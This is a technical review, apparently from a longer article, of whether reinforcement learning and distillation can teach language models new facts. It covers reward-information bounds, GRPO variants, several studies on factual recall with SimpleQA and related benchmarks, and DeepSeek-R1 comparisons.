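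If we call any later training "pretraining" because it adds many facts, the claim becomes true by definition and we learn nothing about models from it. To learn facts at any stage, a model needs text that states them often and in varied wording, and some protection for what it already knows. Distillation of mathematical reasoning does not provide such text, so this kind of distillation does not add facts "alone". That conclusion does not extend to distillation in general, because the word also covers training on synthetic factual text.

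The first Active Reading experiment is harder to reclassify. It used 20,000 updates, a normal fine-tuning learning rate and about 4 billion words of generated text, far less than the 2 trillion tokens used to train even Gemma 3 1B. It raised accuracy from 7% to 66% on four-fifths of the questions in SimpleQA by training the model on the articles that the answers came from. A developer that did the same, on purpose or because its synthetic data happened to draw heavily on those articles, could report a much higher SimpleQA score without a new pretraining run, even though its model had learned little about anything else.

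## How much a reward can teach a model about a fact

Reinforcement learning gives a model a score for each answer it writes, but no text that states the fact. The score depends on the correct answer, so it carries some information about the fact, but very little when the model rarely gives that answer.

### From a reward to a change in the weights

Most RL on language models uses an update rule called a policy gradient. Let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, and let *R*(*y*) be the reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give the standard form of the update, an average over the model's own answers:

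∇*J* = average of *R*(*y*) · ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. Supervised fine-tuning also follows ∇ log π(*y* | *x*), but for an answer that someone supplied. In RL, the model has to produce the right answer itself before training can reward it.

Developers usually compare answers with one another. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model answers the same question *G* times, and an advantage takes the place of the reward in the update:

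*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward of answer *i* and *r̄* is the group's mean reward. If one of eight answers is right, the mean is 1/8, so the right answer has an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong one has −1/8. If all eight are wrong, the mean and every advantage are 0, so the reward doesn't change the weights.

Standard GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group with *k* right answers, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact result:

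update = (√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*) · (*s*₊ − *s*₋)

where *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the averages of ∇ log π over the right and the wrong answers. With eight answers, the first factor is 0.5 when half are right, 0.33 when one is right, and zero when all or none are. Some developers add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. *Beyond Variance* (2026) notes that this penalty still acts when every answer is wrong, but it contains no information about the right one.

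Groups in which every answer gets the same reward are common even in mathematics. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports on 800 groups of four answers from a run that trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. In 69% of the groups, the answers were either all right or all wrong.

### How many bits a reward carries

A reward of 1 or 0 carries at most one bit, and much less if the outcome is easy to predict. When the right answer has probability *p*, the average information in the reward is at most

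H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The table compares this with −log₂ *p*, the information conveyed by stating the right answer. It also shows the probability of at least one right answer in a group of eight, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Probability of the right answer | Groups of 8 with a right answer | Bits in one reward, at most | Bits in the stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% | 1 | 1 |
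| 1 in 10 | 57% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 500 | 1.6% | 0.02 | 9.0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.0002 | 16.6 |

Suppose a question asks for a year, and the model considers 500 years equally likely. Identifying the right year takes about 9 bits of information, which one training sentence can provide. A guess is right once in 500 times, and a wrong guess rules out only one year, providing about 0.003 bits. The reward therefore provides an average of 0.02 bits per guess, or at most 0.17 bits for a group of eight.

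The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel makes the same comparison in *bits per sample*, with the example "The sky is". Pretraining immediately raises the tiny probability that an untrained model gives to "blue". With RL, the model would have to try one word after another from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Patel adds that RL updates are very noisy when *p* is low, because most batches contain no right answer and a few produce a sudden large change.

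Comparing H(*p*) with −log₂ *p* can mislead when *p* is high, because H(*p*) averages over right and wrong outcomes, while −log₂ *p* covers only the case in which the model's favourite answer is right. When *p* is 0.9, H(*p*) is 0.47 bits and −log₂ *p* is 0.15 bits, but this does not mean that a reward provides more information than the answer itself. The problem does not arise with 500 equally likely years, because stating the year gives 9 bits whichever year it is.

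### The argument from Thinking Machines

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, makes a more formal version of this argument. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. The article argues that the number of bits supervised learning provides grows with the number of tokens, while a policy gradient provides "only O(1) bits per episode". An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and O(1) means the amount does not grow with the length of the attempt or the size of the model. If each attempt runs to thousands of tokens, a model absorbs roughly 1,000 times less information per token from RL than from supervised learning.

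The proof starts from the form of the update. For one attempt it is a product, *S* · Adv, where *S* is the gradient of the log-probability of the text that the model wrote and Adv is the advantage. Given the model's current state and training history, *S* does not depend on which answers earn a reward. Everything that the update can reveal about the reward must therefore come through the advantage:

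I(update; reward function | history) ≤ H(Adv)

The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the update reveals about the reward function. If the advantage can take *B* different values, the limit is log₂ *B* bits. If the model never earns a reward, the advantage never varies, so the limit is zero and the model learns nothing.

Thinking Machines applied this to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL directly after pretraining. Its training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes 5.3 million answers, each with a reward that carries at most one bit. Even if the model received all 5.3 million bits and used them only to store facts, it could store about 177,000 facts at 30 bits each. If SimpleQA draws on a pool of a billion facts, learning that many would raise the score by less than 0.02 percentage points.

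Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text carries around 1 bit of information per token, and Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* uses a figure of about 3. By either estimate, a few million tokens of text supply the same 5.3 million bits. That is about one batch in the pretraining experiment by Chang and colleagues. Much of the information in text concerns wording, and a model retains only part of its training text, but a pretraining run contains millions of batches of that size.

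The argument also implies that a very small set of trainable weights should be enough for RL, since RL needs to store so little. Thinking Machines tested this on mathematics, and even the smallest standard form of LoRA, with 3 million weights for Llama 3.1 8B, matched training the whole model. Thinking Machines limits the claim to policy gradients. An RL method that trained a model to predict what it observes could extract far more from each attempt.

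### Getting more out of wrong answers

Researchers have proposed several ways for a model to learn from questions it almost always gets wrong. One is to sample more answers, but if only 1 in 500 is right, a group needs about 350 answers to have an even chance of containing a right one. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* recommends a fixed advantage of +1 for every right answer and −1 for every wrong one, so that even a group of all wrong answers changes the weights. But ruling out eight different wrong years leaves 492 of the 500 candidates, which provides only about 0.02 of the 9 bits needed to identify the right year.

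Another fix is to supply the right answer. *EmoGavel* (2026), which trains models to judge emotions, adds the correct output to a group of wrong ones and gives it a positive advantage. The same method would work for facts, but the model would be learning from an answer it was given, as in supervised fine-tuning.

A third approach gives rare successes more weight. *RL2ML* (2026) contrasts the two gradients involved. Ordinary RL follows ∇*p*, while training on the stated answer follows ∇ log *p*, which equals ∇*p* / *p*. At 1 in 500, the second is 500 times stronger. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the gap by writing the logarithm as a series:

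log *p* = −(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)²/2 − (1 − *p*)³/3 − …

Ordinary RL uses only the first term, and the later ones matter most when *p* is small. The method in that paper, MaxRL, includes as many terms as the group has answers. For groups of eight and a right answer with probability 1 in 500, the formulas give these average pushes towards the right answer:

| Training signal | Average push, as a multiple of ∇*p* |
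|---|---|
| Reward minus the group's mean | 0.9 |
| The same, divided by the standard deviation (standard GRPO) | 2.6 |
| MaxRL | 7.9 |
| Stated answer | 500 |

MaxRL's figure is the update from a stated answer multiplied by the share of groups that contain a correct answer, or 500 × 1.6%. Its update is also zero when no answer in the group is correct. A higher learning rate would not close the gap, because it would also magnify the updates from easy questions.

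### Guessing until the answer turns up

RL can still teach a model a fact that its weights do not contain. The grader has the reference answer, and each reward provides a little information about it. If the model guesses the right year by chance, training makes it more likely to give that year again.

Suppose that each reward doubles the probability that the model gives the right year. If that probability starts at 1 in 500, the model needs 500 answers on average to earn its first reward, 250 more to earn its second, and so on. After eight rewards, the probability is just over one half, and the model has given about 1,000 answers, about half of them to earn the first reward.

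Real training runs sample far fewer answers per question. Yang and colleagues sampled five answers per question in each of eight passes through the data, for a total of 40. If each answer's chance of being right stayed at 1 in 500, at least one right answer would appear for only 8% of such questions. At 1 in 100, one would appear for 33%. Yang and colleagues did see training reinforce rare right answers, but they concluded that models produced them too rarely on SimpleQA.

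Years are easier to guess than many other facts. An unusual name that takes 30 bits to specify has a probability of about 1 in a billion, so a model with no knowledge of the answer would need about a billion attempts to earn one reward. A model also rarely learns a fact from reading it once, as the pretraining experiments showed, but each reading helps a little, and even 1,000 readings are a million times fewer than a billion guesses.

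The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports a small test of 60 training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number between 1 and *N*. The results matched the theory, which predicts that the number of attempts needed stays constant when the training signal is the number itself and grows in proportion to *N* when the signal is only "right" or "wrong".

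A more informative reward would change these figures. If the grader marked each wrong year as too early or too late, a model could halve the range with each guess and find the right year among 500 in at most nine attempts. But names have no such order, and a SimpleQA-style grader gives no partial credit. RL can still teach facts with such a grader, but very inefficiently.

By guessing repeatedly, a model learns only about the question it trained on, so learning the year of one album does not help it recall the year of another. To raise a SimpleQA score this way, a developer would have to train on the test questions or on others about the same facts. This would be contamination, and it would take more compute than training on the answers directly.

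### Why a few bits are enough for a skill

Mathematics scores rise quickly under RL even though the rewards carry just as few bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative blog post, notes that as few as ten updates can bring large gains. It suggests this is because every bit of reward concerns success at the task, while most of the information in pretraining text has little to do with that task. The post also concedes that RL cannot teach a model things that take a great many bits to learn, such as a language from scratch.

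For example, suppose a model checks its arithmetic in 10% of its solutions, and checking raises its success rate from 40% to 80%. Checked solutions make up 18% of its right answers. If each round of training makes the model check as often as it did in its right answers, the odds of checking double each round. After five rounds, the model checks 78% of its solutions. Rewards from every problem strengthen the same habit, which also helps with new problems. By contrast, 1,000 unrelated questions about years require 1,000 separate answers of 9 bits each, and a reward on one doesn't help with the rest.

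A model may need to store very little to get better at mathematics. Morris and colleagues used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K while adjusting only 13 parameters, and its accuracy rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of 13 parameters reached 83%. The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough for about seven 30-bit facts, so the gain cannot have come from storing many new facts. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. They caution that they tested only mathematics and that Qwen may have encountered similar problems in pretraining. Llama models improved less with so few parameters.

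Skills can also build on one another. Patel points out that a reward carries the most information when the model succeeds about half the time, so it helps to order tasks by difficulty. A model that masters easy problems has a better chance on harder ones and soon earns rewards for those too. This doesn't work for arbitrary facts, because learning a hundred certification dates does not make the next one easier to guess.

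A study of chess shows in more detail what RL can find. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of written-out search, and then trained them on puzzles with RL. A model earned a reward only if it played every move of the solution correctly. The 1,480 test puzzles shared no board positions with the training data, so RL never directly rewarded the moves the test required.

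On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. In one example, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one, but during RL the right move became the most probable. The model had learned something from other puzzles that applied to this one. It couldn't learn an album's certification date this way, however much it practised on other albums.

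However, on hard puzzles it was also more common for the right move to stay outside the top three while a wrong move that the model already favoured became more likely. In the larger models, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly rose. A probability below 5% is also not very low for a chess move. A position often has 30 or more legal moves, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for a random guess among 500 possible years.

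RL does not always find a better procedure, even in chess. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) tested four versions of a model on 100 positions. The final version, after RL, followed the rules more often. It proposed a legal move 61% of the time, and RL eliminated false claims of checkmate. But every version chose the best move in only 9–10% of positions.

Factual recall partly resembles both cases. Each fact is arbitrary, but a model may use the same procedure to retrieve many of them, as Zucchet and colleagues found with their invented biographies. Rewards on one set of questions could therefore improve retrieval in general and raise the score on other questions, provided that the model had already learned the answers in pretraining.

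## Experiments on reinforcement learning and factual recall

Rewarding a model for correct answers to some factual questions can improve its answers to others, at least on easier tests. Yang and colleagues trained three small models this way, then tested them on questions about different facts. Scores rose by 5 to 16 points on three widely used question sets, but not on SimpleQA.

### Training models to answer directly

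The three models were the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The prompt required a single concise answer, without any written reasoning first. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each answer with the reference and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The models learned from these rewards through GRPO, with five answers per question.

Yang and colleagues used TriviaQA and SimpleQA, along with Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. They split each set into training and test questions and trained separate models on each set. To remove test questions that shared a fact with the training questions, they had the 72-billion-parameter model compare each test question with the most similar training questions. This removed 310 of 3,610 test questions from Natural Questions, but only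 6 of 2,198 from SimpleQA.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after RL.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 → 69.9 | 30.2 → 46.4 | 23.5 → 31.4 | 5.4 → 4.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.9 → 65.9 | 22.8 → 36.9 | 21.1 → 27.5 | 3.6 → 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.4 → 59.9 | 21.4 → 34.1 | 17.0 → 22.3 | 4.2 → 3.9 |

On SimpleQA, the three models together gave 288 correct answers out of 6,576 before training and 284 after. The small changes for individual models are probably noise.

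Other kinds of training on the same questions helped less. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers changed Natural Questions scores by −0.7 to +2.6 points, although on PopQA it came within 2 points of RL. Rejection fine-tuning, in which a model repeatedly samples answers and trains on its own correct ones, added 2.5 to 6.6 points on Natural Questions. None of these methods raised a SimpleQA score by more than 0.4 points.

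Some of the measured gain may come from the models learning to phrase answers in a way that the automatic judge recognises. Yang and colleagues had people check 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it. The judge accepted 45 of the first group and 59 of the second, a gain of 14, but the human reviewers accepted 56 and 64, a gain of only 8. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 right ones from before RL and 5 from after it. The samples are too small to show how much wording matters, though wording alone is unlikely to explain a 16-point rise.

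The gain on Natural Questions did not shrink in larger models:

| Model | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.4 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27.9 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 34.6 | 49.6 |

After RL, the 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched the pre-RL score of a model ten times its size. On a test like this one, post-training can therefore raise a score nearly as much as a far larger pretraining run would.

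### Where the gains came from

RL seems mostly to have made the models more likely to give answers they already gave occasionally. On Natural Questions, a model after RL did about as well in one or two attempts as the original model did in 16 or 32. The gap between the two models narrowed considerably as the number of attempts rose to 256. If RL had added many new facts, the original model should have stayed well behind however often it tried, although lucky guesses would also narrow the gap.

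RL was more likely to correct a mistake when the original model had found the answer more often. Yang and colleagues took the test questions that a model missed before RL when it always chose the most probable token, and sampled 128 answers to each from that same model. RL corrected 6–13% of the mistakes when none of the sampled answers was right, about 52% when 9 to 16 were right, and about 84% when at least 65 were right.

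The researchers then asked which training questions had helped most. They grouped the questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how often the original model got them right, trained on samples of equal size from three groups, and compared the results with training on all the questions.

| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of the full gain from training on this group alone (%) |
|---|---|
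| 0 | 83 |
| 3 to 64 | 70 |
| 65 or more | 31 |

Questions with no correct answers made up only about 18% of the training data, but Yang and colleagues write that they drive about 83% of the gain. The figures for the three groups of questions add up to 184%, so the groups' contributions must overlap. Training on different questions produces much of the same improvement, as one would expect if RL improves a way of retrieving facts that applies to many questions.

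Questions with almost no rewards may have been so useful because they still produced some right answers. They made up 18% of the 10,000 training questions, or about 1,800, and 40 attempts at each make 72,000. If one attempt in 500 is right, 144 answers are rewarded, and more as training makes right answers more likely. This is far too few to teach the model 1,800 facts, but it may be enough to strengthen a general habit. Questions that the model already gets right teach it less, because a group of answers that are all right has no effect on training.

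### Why SimpleQA scores stayed flat

Yang and colleagues blame scarce rewards for the poor result on SimpleQA. They found a similar effect on Natural Questions. When they rewarded only answers that matched the reference exactly, Llama earned fewer rewards and its score rose by 2 points instead of 16. They conclude that RL on facts works only if the model already answers some questions correctly.

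A lack of rewards is probably only part of the explanation. When the researchers trained models on one of the easier question sets, scores rose on the other easier sets but not consistently on SimpleQA. These models had received plenty of rewards, so a lack of them can't explain that result. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues offer a second reason, that most SimpleQA questions require facts these models don't have.

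If a model that scores 4% encodes only 8% of the answers, for example, perfect recall would raise its score only to 8%. The flat results therefore fit the view that RL does not add facts. They don't show that RL fails to improve recall of obscure facts a model has stored, because these models may have stored very few of the facts in SimpleQA.

### Training a model that thinks

In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) used RL to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that thinks before it answers, on TriviaQA questions without search. The reward was 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly and 0.5 for one that contained it among other words, with a small penalty for leaving out the required answer tags.

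This reward trains the model both to find the right answer and to state it without extra words. Ma and Hewitt therefore scored the answers in two ways. The first counted only exact matches as correct. In the second, GPT-5-mini extracted the model's single final answer, which counted as correct if it contained the reference answer.

| Test | Exact match, before → after (%) | Extracted answer, before → after (%) |
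|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5 → 63.6 | 60.1 → 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 6.0 → 18.2 | 30.7 → 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 7.5 → 17.0 | 25.5 → 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 1.8 → 3.3 | 3.5 → 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, exact-match accuracy rose by 27.1 points, but extracted-answer accuracy rose by only 9.9. The remaining 17.2 points, nearly two-thirds of the exact-match gain, came from better formatting. On SimpleQA, extracted-answer accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The exact-match gain of 1.5 points was significant, so someone who looked only at exact matches could conclude that RL had nearly doubled the model's factual knowledge.

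Supervised fine-tuning on the original model's successful reasoning raised the extracted-answer score to 63.8% on TriviaQA and 4.0% on SimpleQA. RL scored clearly higher on TriviaQA but almost the same on SimpleQA. Fine-tuning on the TriviaQA answers alone, with no real reasoning before them, did much worse, and the model answered only about 26% of TriviaQA questions correctly on a slightly different measure.

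After RL, the model's average thinking length on TriviaQA rose only from 94 to 107 tokens, and its thinking did not become noticeably more logical. Often the model came up with the right name sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and settled on an invented Pakistani writer, while the RL-trained model gave Rudyard Kipling at once. Ma and Hewitt also found that telling the original model to think step by step raised its TriviaQA score by 1.1 points but did not help it on mathematics problems. They suspect that RL on mathematics had taught the model to reason well about mathematics but not to search its own memory.

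### Why thinking helps recall

Thinking helps models recall stored facts even when a question requires no reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman et al.) found two reasons for this by changing what Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote before its answer.

The first is extra computation. A model processes each token in a fixed number of layers, which may not be enough to find a hard fact. Each additional token gives it another pass through those layers, and attention lets later passes use the results of earlier ones. The extra tokens may help regardless of their content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length.

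| What the model had before its answer | SimpleQA Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Repeated filler | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| Its own thinking | 27.9 | 56.9 |

On both SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions, a set of simple factual questions built from templates, filler gave at least three-quarters of the gain from real thinking when the model had one attempt per question. Some of that gain could come from switching on the thinking mode, since the model may have had more training in that mode. But a single "Let me think." in the same mode helped less than the long filler, so length also matters. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

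For example, the model gave 2019 as the year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. With its normal thinking, which only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run, it gave the correct year, 2018. It also gave 2018 after long filler, but not after the single sentence.

The second reason is that writing down related facts can help a model recall an answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the gain that thinking gives over repeated attempts. Filler of about the same length helped much less. In one case, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after listing the first nine.

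How much each of the two mechanisms matters seems to depend on the number of attempts. Filler works almost as well as real thinking on the first attempt, but falls well short of it over many attempts. Related facts may therefore matter most for answers that a model finds only rarely.

False facts in a model's thinking can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a version of the model with web search to check the facts in 100 samples of its thinking for each question. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were true and 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared samples for the same question. Keeping only samples with true facts would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%, but this selection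 relied on web search.

These findings suggest that RL on mathematics could raise factual scores without any factual training questions, because it makes models think at length and thinking improves recall. They also raise the possibility of rewarding true statements in a model's thinking.

### Rewarding true statements and refusals

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried such a reward on two models with 7 billion parameters. One was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The total reward for an answer had three parts:

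- 1 for the correct format, or −1 for an incorrect one
- 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal, or −1 for a wrong answer
- the share of factual statements in the thinking that an outside knowledge source supported, from 0 to 1

Ren and colleagues tested the distilled model on 300 SimpleQA questions before and after training. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7% and refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, but the number of correct answers stayed at five.

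The second part of the reward largely explains this result. If a guess has probability *p* of being right, its average reward is

2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

A refusal earns 1, so refusing earns more on average than guessing unless *p*, the model's chance of answering correctly, is above 2/3. On SimpleQA, a model this small should therefore refuse nearly every question. When the researchers changed the reward for a refusal to −1, guessing became the better choice at any *p* above zero. Refusals returned to 20.3%, and wrong answers rose to 78.7%.

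Ren and colleagues conclude that the model learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The SimpleQA result is weak evidence for this. The model refused 61 more questions than before and lost no correct answers, but it had attempted 239 questions and got only five right. If it had refused 61 of those at random, it would have lost only one or two correct answers on average.

The reward for true statements did not help on SimpleQA either. With every combination of rewards that the researchers tried, the distilled model answered between three and six of the 300 questions correctly. Its F-score still rose from 1.9% to 2.1% with the full reward, because it gave fewer wrong answers.

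For comparison, the study also tested supervised fine-tuning, which raised the number of correct answers from 5 to 23 for one model and from 7 to 30 for the other. The fine-tuning data may have supplied some of the facts, or the training may have restored recall that earlier post-training had weakened. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but its results show that supervised fine-tuning can do better than RL on SimpleQA.

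### Facts arranged in a hierarchy

In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) argue that RL teaches models to navigate the facts they have stored, especially facts that form a hierarchy. They dispute the view, which many researchers have held, that post-training improves reasoning at some expense to factual recall.

Zhang and colleagues use medical codes as their main example. In one standard list, code 57.95 means the replacement of a urinary catheter. A model may not recall this directly, but it can first recall the chapter, then the range of codes from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure. The researchers compared eight pairs of released models, each with a version trained to reason and an instruction-tuned version that answers without long thinking. They also tried a structured prompt that told both versions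 to go through the hierarchy step by step. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the pairs, with the instruction-tuned version first.

| Pair | PopQA, direct question | Medical codes, direct question | Medical codes, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 43.0, 51.3 | 54.1, 77.8 | 71.7, 79.2 |
| Two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 | 42.9, 42.9 | 52.6, 79.4 | 78.5, 77.4 |
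| Two versions of Kimi-K2 | 50.7, 58.0 | 59.5, 83.4 | 75.0, 83.0 |
| Two versions of Qwen3-8B | 20.5, 23.7 | 33.8, 40.0 | 40.6, 42.1 |

The structured prompt removed most of the gap on medical codes. This suggests that the instruction-tuned models had much of the necessary knowledge but did not use it when asked directly.

However, the result may not carry over to SimpleQA. The medical code questions are multiple choice, so a model that knows only the chapter can rule out some options, and part of the advantage may come from this kind of inference. PopQA has no such hierarchy or answer options, and its gaps are smaller. The two versions of DeepSeek-V3.1 had the same PopQA score despite a 27-point gap on medical codes. A SimpleQA fact such as an album's certification date is more like a PopQA fact, since a model has no hierarchy to help find it.

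In another test, Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and R1 to find the closest shared category of two patent codes. V3 recalled the path through the hierarchy better than R1 when the path was short, but worse when it was longer. This supports the idea that reasoning helps with long chains, although the test had only 20 questions at each path length.

The released models differ in more than RL, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They used a large public collection of text to estimate how often a subject and its answer appear together. They trained Qwen3-8B with RL on PopQA questions that it got wrong and whose answers never appeared with the subject in that text. They then tested it on questions about different kinds of facts, which it had also gotten wrong but whose answers often appeared with the subject. RL raised accuracy on these questions from 0% to 10.1%, compared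 with 1.0% after supervised fine-tuning. A larger Qwen model went from 0% to 7.1%.

The starting point of 0% is somewhat misleading because the researchers selected questions that the model missed in three attempts. Another attempt would probably have produced a few right answers without training. But the same applies to the fine-tuned model, so most of the difference probably comes from RL.

Zhang and colleagues disagree with Yang and colleagues about why RL works. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, training repeatedly on the model's own correct answers reached 9.6% accuracy, which was statistically indistinguishable from RL. The model seems to have gained little from being trained to make wrong answers less likely. Yang's team found that a similar method did clearly worse than RL, possibly because they sampled new answers only once per pass through the data, while Zhang's team did so for every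 batch. When Zhang's team sampled only once per pass in RL, accuracy fell from 10.1% to 7.7%.

The study also helps explain why distilled models recall facts poorly. On direct questions about medical codes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 37.5%, compared with 48.2% for a version trained to reason. The researchers read 40 of the distilled model's wrong responses. In about 80% of them, the model copied the style of R1's thinking, using words such as "wait", but never really gave up its first idea or searched for alternatives.

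### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Comparing pairs of released models shows whether these effects also occur in large models. The technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Both started from the same base model, so they had the same pretraining.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 |
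| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0 | 63.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.2 points higher on SimpleQA than DeepSeek-V3 without new pretraining. This contradicts the claim that post-training cannot raise the score, though the gain is small compared with the one in mathematics. The gain doesn't show that RL added facts, because R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers and V3 normally does not, which may account for the difference. R1's post-training also included supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, some of them answers to factual questions, so RL may not be responsible for the whole gain.

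On Chinese SimpleQA, a similar test in Chinese, R1 scored 4.3 points lower than V3. DeepSeek attributes the drop mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after RL for safety, and estimates that R1 would have scored over 70% without that stage. If so, safety training lowered R1's score by more than 6 points by making it refuse questions, and the drop does not show that the model forgot facts.

DeepSeek also tested R1 at different stages of training. After fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, the company applied RL on mathematics, programming, science and logic. During this RL stage, the SimpleQA score rose from 17.8% to 28.2%. This is the largest SimpleQA gain from RL described here, and the training targeted reasoning rather than factual recall.

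Much of the 10.4-point gain may be a recovery of earlier performance. The version before RL scored 7 points below DeepSeek-V3, so the first fine-tuning had probably made recall worse. RL brought the score back to V3's level and then added about 3 points. RL also made the model better at using its thinking, and the studies of Gemini show that thinking helps recall. The score could have fallen and risen without any change in the stored facts.

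OpenAI's models showed a similar pattern. *DeepSeek-R1* lists SimpleQA scores of 38.2% for GPT-4o and 47.0% for a later version of o1, but it isn't known whether those two share a base model.

### Would RL help a stronger model?

The controlled experiments in which SimpleQA scores stayed flat all used models that started at about 5% or less. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest of them, started at 3.5%. Yang and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only on Natural Questions. They argue that RL requires a model that is sometimes right. A model that answers half of the SimpleQA questions correctly would easily meet that condition, so their results do not rule out that RL would improve its score.

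The size of the gain would depend on how many of the missed answers the model has stored. Suppose a model gets 55% of the questions right and, for a third of the rest, gives the right answer in about one attempt in ten. If RL corrected 52% of the mistakes in that third, as it did for Natural Questions items with a similar success rate, the score would rise by about 8 points, minus any questions the model newly got wrong. If the model almost never produced the missing answers, the gain would be much smaller.

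Further RL may improve recall less in leading models. They have already gone through a great deal of RL and usually think before they answer, so they may have made much of the possible improvement. For example, GPT-5 with thinking recalled about 87% of the prominent WikiProfile facts it had stored.

No public experiment seems to settle the question. The R1 result comes closest, because the model already answered 17.8% of the questions before RL. But DeepSeek trained it on reasoning problems, and the gain included recovery from an earlier loss. Researchers could test the question directly by taking a model that already does well on SimpleQA Verified, training it with RL on other factual questions, and keeping the prompt, thinking budget and refusal rules the same. They would also need to compare many attempts per question before and after training, to distinguish better recall of known facts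 from learning new ones.

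## Factual scores, model size and release date

New models clearly beat older ones of the same size on science questions that require reasoning, but do hardly any better on obscure facts, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI published this study in April 2026 and revised it after criticism. Developers used far more reinforcement learning and distillation in 2026 than in 2023, so new models should also clearly do better on obscure facts if these methods had greatly improved factual recall.

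### Li's test

Li wanted questions that a model can answer only if it has stored the fact. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200, from well known to very obscure. The largest group, 557 questions, comes from Wikidata and often asks what year an institution such as a museum or university was founded. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. GPT-5 wrote 401 questions, mostly easy, and the remaining 97 are manual or supplementary additions.

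Li sorted the questions into seven tiers using six models of increasing size, from a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs in the third tier, for example, if Qwen3 32B answers it correctly and Qwen2.5 7B does not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six missed. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model had answered them correctly and a larger one had not.

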